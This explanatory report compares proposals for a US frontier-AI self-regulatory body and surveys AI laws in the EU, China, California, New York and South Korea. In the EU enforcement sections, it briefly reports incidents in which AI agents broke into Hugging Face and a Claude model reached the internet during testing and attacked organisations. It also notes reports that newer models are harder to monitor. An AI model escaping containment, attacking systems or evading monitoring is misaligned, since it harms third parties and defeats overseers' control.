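Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A month later Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, described his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His version would test models as well as set standards. The table compares both proposals with Thomas's design from July.

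| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of frontier models, at first by training compute | Developers whose models pass set scores on benchmarks | Developers of frontier models, at first by training compute |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent majority of two or three; developers elect the rest |
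| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, agency unnamed | An agency built around CAISI |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A levy on companies that sell computing power |
| Staff pay | Market rates | Enough to attract world-class talent | About $1 million a year for top engineers |
| Enforcement | Yearly outside audits; no penalties specified | Voluntary tests, later a required pass before US release | Audits, extra tests, fines and suspension of models |

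Google's design is the mildest. Until the FARO has its own standards, each developer would write its own safety framework and auditors would check whether the developer had followed it. A developer could therefore set itself an easy standard and pass. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, such as the model cards that developers already publish. The developer could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence.

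Google supports its case by listing existing bodies, including NERC, FINRA and the American Medical Association. The last is a poor example because it represents doctors, while state medical boards license them and can stop them from practising.

Hassabis concentrates on testing. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. In an emergency, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers. The essay does not explain how companies could agree to a slowdown without facing antitrust claims, or how they could appeal against a failed test.

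Thomas gives the most detail on enforcement. The staff who audit developers would be separate from those who design the tests. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle. A formal decision could go to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as additional tests, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models mainly to the agency.

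Thomas's April plan relied on fees from AI developers to fund the SRO. The July version would instead charge companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. A 0.1% levy would raise $100 million for every $100 billion spent on computing, enough to pay 100 engineers $1 million each. The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any single developer. But Google both sells computing power and develops models, so some of the money would still come from companies the SRO regulates.

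### The risk of capture

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that depends on its members may come to serve their interests. Nguyen and colleagues compare such an organization to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage bonds that later failed.

FINRA's predecessor provides a closer example. In 1994, when Nasdaq share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents), two economists noticed that dealers almost never quoted many popular shares at odd eighths. By avoiding odd eighths, the dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250, compared with $125 at the smallest possible gap.

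The National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became part of FINRA, was supposed to police these dealers, but it also owned the market. In 1996 the SEC found that it had not supervised the dealers properly. According to Thomas, the SEC then required more diverse boards with seats for the public. The economists could discover the problem because the prices were public. If an AI body kept its tests and audits secret, outsiders would have much more trouble noticing that it had become lenient.

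FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI body might have a dozen. Joseph Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, worries that a smaller membership makes regulatory capture more likely. Thomas argues that the public and the supervising agency can watch a dozen companies closely, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. Thomas also expects AI developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, and doubts that compliance costs would keep out newcomers, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars.

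The argument about rivalry works for rules that hurt some members more than others. OpenAI would welcome enforcement of a rule that only Google found difficult. But the Nasdaq dealers were also competitors, and they all gained from wide gaps between buying and selling prices. AI developers might similarly agree on long deadlines for repairs or a narrow definition of reportable incidents.

An independent majority on the board is the usual protection. Thomas originally wanted a seat for every member company but later preferred elections. With a dozen companies on the board, an independent majority of two or three would bring it to 26 or 27 people, too many to work well. Thomas would also require every new independent director to win majorities among both the industry directors and the independent ones. This is meant to produce directors whom the companies respect, but it has a serious flaw,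 because five of nine industry directors could block any candidate who seemed too strict.

Under the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, no AI company would pay for writing the standards. Companies would instead fund shared testing tools and promise several years of access to their models, including those they use only internally. Research organisations and civil-rights groups would do the evaluations. This protects the most sensitive decisions, but it requires neutral funding, and Congress has given CAISI very little money.

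The companies' enthusiasm for Hassabis's plan could be a warning. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct federal regulation. Perhaps they see it as a workable compromise or expect to control it. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. For example, Google's proposed body would deal with cyber attacks and weapons, while Google's paper leaves jobs and privacy to other policies.

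### Weak enforcement

FINRA's penalties may not deter large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some of them find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to spend enough on compliance. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". Kahn cites a consulting firm, SLCG, which found that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to deserve it.

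The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions by FINRA in 2025, down from 552 the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). A drop in cases does not necessarily mean that a regulator has become less strict, because cases also fall when firms behave better. FINRA's total fines rose by $11.6 million in the same year.

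FINRA is harder on individuals than on firms. In 2025 it expelled one firm but barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. Thomas would give an AI body a similar power by licensing the safety officers who approve each developer's tests. An officer who could lose that licence would have a good reason to refuse to sign a misleading report. But a chief executive could still pressure the officer, so the body should be able to penalise senior managers too.

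A delay like the one Anthropic suffered in June can hurt an AI developer much more than a fine. An SRO that could postpone a release would therefore not need enormous fines, but it would need to offer quick appeals.

### A supervisor that understands the technology

Bessent's plan would put the new body under the SEC. Thomas acknowledges that no agency has more experience supervising self-regulatory organizations, but the SEC cannot evaluate a model's ability to hack computers or help build a biological weapon. It also lacks the secure facilities for such work.

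If the body proposed a limit on hacking ability that was far too generous, an agency without technical experts would probably approve it. Supporters could reply that the SEC would only have to make sure that the body followed fair procedures, while the body's engineers made the technical judgements, but a check on procedures would probably not catch a bad limit.

An agency can learn to supervise a new field, however. In 2005 FERC mainly regulated energy markets, but over the next year and a half it created an office for grid reliability, certified NERC and approved 83 standards. The SEC would have more to learn, because FERC already knew the electricity industry. The SEC could ask CAISI to review the rules, but CAISI would then be doing the important part of the supervision, and it would be simpler to give CAISI the job openly, as Thomas suggests.

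Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA never had this problem. They propose a small group with security clearances that would use intelligence to improve the tests without letting the government write them. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go only to the developer, and the most dangerous details would be classified. They want these categories fixed before the first test, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

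### Private power and public accountability

Voters cannot remove the directors of an SRO, even though its decisions can end a person's career. FINRA publishes its proposed rules, its budget and its use of fines. But Thomas accepts that critics find it too secretive, and that people it investigates lack the constitutional protection against self-incrimination they would have in a criminal case.

Courts have forced some improvements. FINRA changed its rules on expulsion after the appeals court's 2024 ruling for Alpine Securities, and a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. Hoefer would go further and end a mandatory AI scheme after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. An expiry date would force the body to show results, but it would also let developers who disliked the body block its renewal, so Congress should not have to rebuild the whole system each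 time.

A government agency would be more directly accountable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Thomas concedes that Congress could give such an agency all of an SRO's advantages, but argues that it never has. That is partly too pessimistic, since the NRC already gets most of its money from fees on the companies it regulates, and the SEC pays its staff more than the normal federal scale. But no agency pays its engineers $1 million a year, and this is probably the strongest practical argument for a private body.

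Foreign governments may not accept such a body's decisions. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to distrust an American organisation that AI companies fund. They suggest reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

### What an executive order could not provide

A president could encourage developers to form an SRO, but an executive order could not give it NERC's powers. The table compares NERC with a body that had no statutory authority.

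| | NERC | AI body under an executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow its rules | Every user, owner and operator of the main grid | Companies that join |
| How a rule becomes binding | FERC approves it | Members agree to it by contract |
| Penalties | Fines and limits on operations | Whatever members have accepted, such as expulsion |
| Funding | Charges that reach electricity users | Voluntary dues |
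| If the body does nothing | FERC can order a standard and punish companies directly | An agency can ask it to act |
| What could end it | An act of Congress | A new president, or members leaving |

Such a body would resemble NERC before 2005. Members would follow its rules when compliance was cheap or helped their reputations, and government contracts could give them another reason to comply. But a company that expected to fail a test could leave, and expulsion would be little punishment for it.

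Hoefer defends a voluntary start by pointing out that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. But by then the SEC directly regulated brokers who had not joined, while an AI developer that stayed out of a voluntary body would have no equivalent regulator.

A statute would also take time to produce results. NERC had existed for 35 years when the 2003 blackout happened, but its standards did not become enforceable until June 2007. Only a voluntary body could have met Hassabis's end-of-year target.

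The best reason to begin without Congress is to get the technical work done early. FERC could approve 83 standards so soon after the 2005 law because NERC had spent decades writing rules for the grid. AI developers could start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major American developer except xAI when Thomas wrote in April. If the Forum began drafting standards and building tests now, a future regulator could adopt the good ones quickly. The regulator would have to check them carefully, though, because no one could have overruled the companies that wrote them.

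## Regulators with legal power over AI models in Europe, Asia and US states

Some governments already have statutory powers over AI models that an American president lacks. The European Union can order a developer to hand over a model for testing and can take the model off the market. China does not let a company offer a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted its safety file. California, New York and South Korea have narrower laws, which mostly require developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report accidents. Most of these laws are so new that regulators have hardly used them.

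### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

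The Act imposes extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes this risk in models above its compute threshold, but the European Commission can add other models because of their measured abilities, their number of users or the tools they can use. A small model that is excellent at writing exploits could therefore still be subject to the extra duties.

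Article 55 of the Act lists the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines that hold it, though the Act does not define "adequate". These duties cover both the theft of a model and the harm a model can do to others.

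#### The security chapter of the Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least non-state hackers and their own insiders. This minimum roughly matches level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Each developer judges for itself whether to expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, and should add them to the list if it does.

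Some of the measures are specific enough for an assessor to check. Signatories agree to encrypt stored weights, keep a register of every device that holds them, and regularly review who has access. They also have to treat the model as a possible insider threat and run it in an environment it cannot easily escape. The security commitment does not apply to a model weaker than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

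A signatory sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time the model goes on sale, but does not have to wait for approval. After a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send a first report, or two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

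#### The advantage of a harmonised standard

Signing the code helps a company show that it complies, but following a harmonised standard would give it a stronger defence. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, officials must presume that a developer that follows it meets the duties it covers. If a standard limited outgoing data to a certain number of bytes a second, for example, a developer that stayed under the limit would not have to argue that its protection against copying was "adequate".

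Without such a standard for general-purpose models, a developer that does not sign the code has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

### The AI Office's powers

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which will not let officials test its exploit-writing model, puts the model on sale in Europe. The AI Office can start by demanding documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the office must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, set a deadline and warn the company about the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

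The office can test the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, specifies that officials can ask for a model's weights, the machines that run it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the officials are testing. Transluce, by contrast, has to ask OpenAI for any access beyond what the two agreed.

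The third power is to require changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to fix its documentation or copyright policy at any time. It can demand measures against a systemic risk, such as hacking, only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding.

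The same article allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. This would normally follow an investigation, but under the July regulation the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look suggests that the provider has broken the Act.

Finally, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or that refuses any of these demands. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside lawyers can see the evidence. The EU's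 Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The company in the example could still refuse the test, but it would risk a large fine and the loss of the European market. The procedure also gives developers some of the protections Anthropic lacked during the June export controls. The Commission might issue an emergency order just as suddenly, but it would have to identify an infringement of a published law.

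### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began, in a package called the AI Omnibus. The main change postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026.

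The amendments did not change the powers over general-purpose models, so developers of frontier models gained nothing from the postponement. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 labels new and amended passages, and it has no such labels on Articles 91, 92 and 93, which contain these powers.

### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Andreas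 Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the "simple request for information" more complicated than its title suggests (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The office's first difficult cases came from the summer's accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

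dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the companies had already supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

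On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced any model evaluation, recall or fine.

Four months is a short time for a European investigation, but the British institute, which cannot compel anyone, published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra within three weeks of testing it. Expertise explains part of the difference. In the spring the AI Office had more than 140 staff but only about 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is slightly more than CAISI's whole staff in May. The scientific panel has 60 experts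 but did not hold its second regular meeting until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

#### Whether the Act covers accidents in testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' accidents happened during tests, so several lawyers doubted that the Act applied to them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

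The Commission's position seems stronger for a model that was already on sale than for an unreleased one, like the model partly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. This is because the provider of a model on sale has to keep assessing its risks for as long as people use it. If the lawyers are right, EU law has the same gap for internal models as Executive Order 14409.

### China's filing system

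Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The filing works like a licence because the company cannot launch the service until officials accept it. An app that only uses another company's approved model goes through a simpler local registration.

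The company first assesses itself, then sends the provincial CAC office its results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and a description of its training data. Officials can test the service themselves before the CAC decides. The process often takes months.

The assessment follows a technical standard with unusually clear pass marks. A standards committee published the first version in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025 with the same basic approach. Under the 2024 version:

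- Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions.

The last two rules work well together because a developer could pass a test of forbidden questions by making its model refuse nearly everything, but that model would then fail on the ordinary questions. An American standard for hacking requests could use the same two limits to test whether a filter like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 refuses too many harmless requests.

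China's standard is a poor template in other ways. Its 31 listed risks include political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers. The list omits the ability to break into a computer network, so a model that wrote excellent exploits could pass. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, including those it uses only for research. China's rules help explain why CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking much more heavily censored in Chinese than in English.

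The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Many are specialised products from banks, hospitals and local companies, so the total is a poor guide to the number of frontier models. The system has made Chinese developers spend time on political tests that do nothing for safety, but it has not stopped them from competing with American developers.

The CAC also uses its powers after a product launches. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that had skipped the filing and tools that removed people's clothes in photographs. Officials can suspend a service and can impose fines under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

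### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds. Each must publish a plan that explains how it measures and responds to catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

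Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report summarizing its risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

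The developer has to send California's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. California's rules on internal models are therefore clearer than the EU's, but the state's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts mainly if it kills or injures someone, so a developer might not have had to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

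The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The state cannot demand a model, test it or block its release. A developer writes its own plan, as it would under Google's proposal for an industry body, but the law punishes a developer that does not follow its published plan.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use that rule against OpenAI in February 2026, alleging that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own plan promised for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's plan, and it exposed a weakness in the law, since it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague plan. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

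### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

New York is creating an office for AI within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules and charge developers for its costs, so it could hire technical staff without depending entirely on the state budget. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

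The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor's changes removed the ban, which was the only part of the bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

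South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Developers of the most advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents and send the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies must have a representative in South Korea.

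The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would not deter a company that spends billions on training. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Its state research institute can advise on testing, but the law does not require every developer to submit a model before release.

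### Powers on paper and powers used

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes | Requests to more than 30 companies; no announced fine or recall |
| China's generative AI rules | CAC | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Yes | Hundreds of services accepted; action against thousands of products |
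| SB 53 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | No | No publicly known fine |
| RAISE Act | New York attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Not yet in force |
| AI Basic Act | South Korean science ministry | 30 million won | Only by ordering a company to stop a violation | Fines suspended for at least a year |

China has used its powers most, but mainly to control what chatbots say. The EU's law is the closest to what supporters of mandatory testing in America want, and the only one in the table that explicitly lets officials examine a frontier model's weights. Nobody yet knows whether an American developer would comply with such a demand or leave the European market, or whether the US government would try to block the demand. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted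 that the new powers would add to existing tension between the Commission and American companies.

Even an unused power can change what companies do, because developers answer a regulator's letter more carefully when a false answer could cost them hundreds of millions of euros. This effect is hard to measure, though, and the companies that signed the code had similar safety plans before the AI Office could fine them.

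### Objections on cost and delay

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. The same month, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

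The Commission replied that there would be no pause, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The companies had a good argument for delaying those rules, since a business cannot plan for a requirement that nobody has finished writing. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because their developers had a code to follow and a year to adjust without fines.

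The EU's system also causes less delay than critics suggest. A developer does not need permission to release a model, so the law need not delay a launch unless officials intervene. Some products have reached Europe late or not at all. In 2024, for instance, Meta withheld a model that could interpret images and blamed unpredictable European regulation. But that dispute was mainly about training on people's personal data, which an older law covers.

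Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU also insists that its AI Act is strong enough, because it threatens companies with large fines or even bans if they don't reduce risks (AFP, 2026, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

In the United States, technology companies object most to following a different law in each state. New York partly addressed this objection by copying much of California's text, so a developer can reuse most of its paperwork. The cost of the paperwork is modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, several of which were already publishing similar plans.

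Other critics think European regulators are doing too little. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want officials to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its model scored in tests. The AI Office can already legally do this, but it would need more people who can run the tests.
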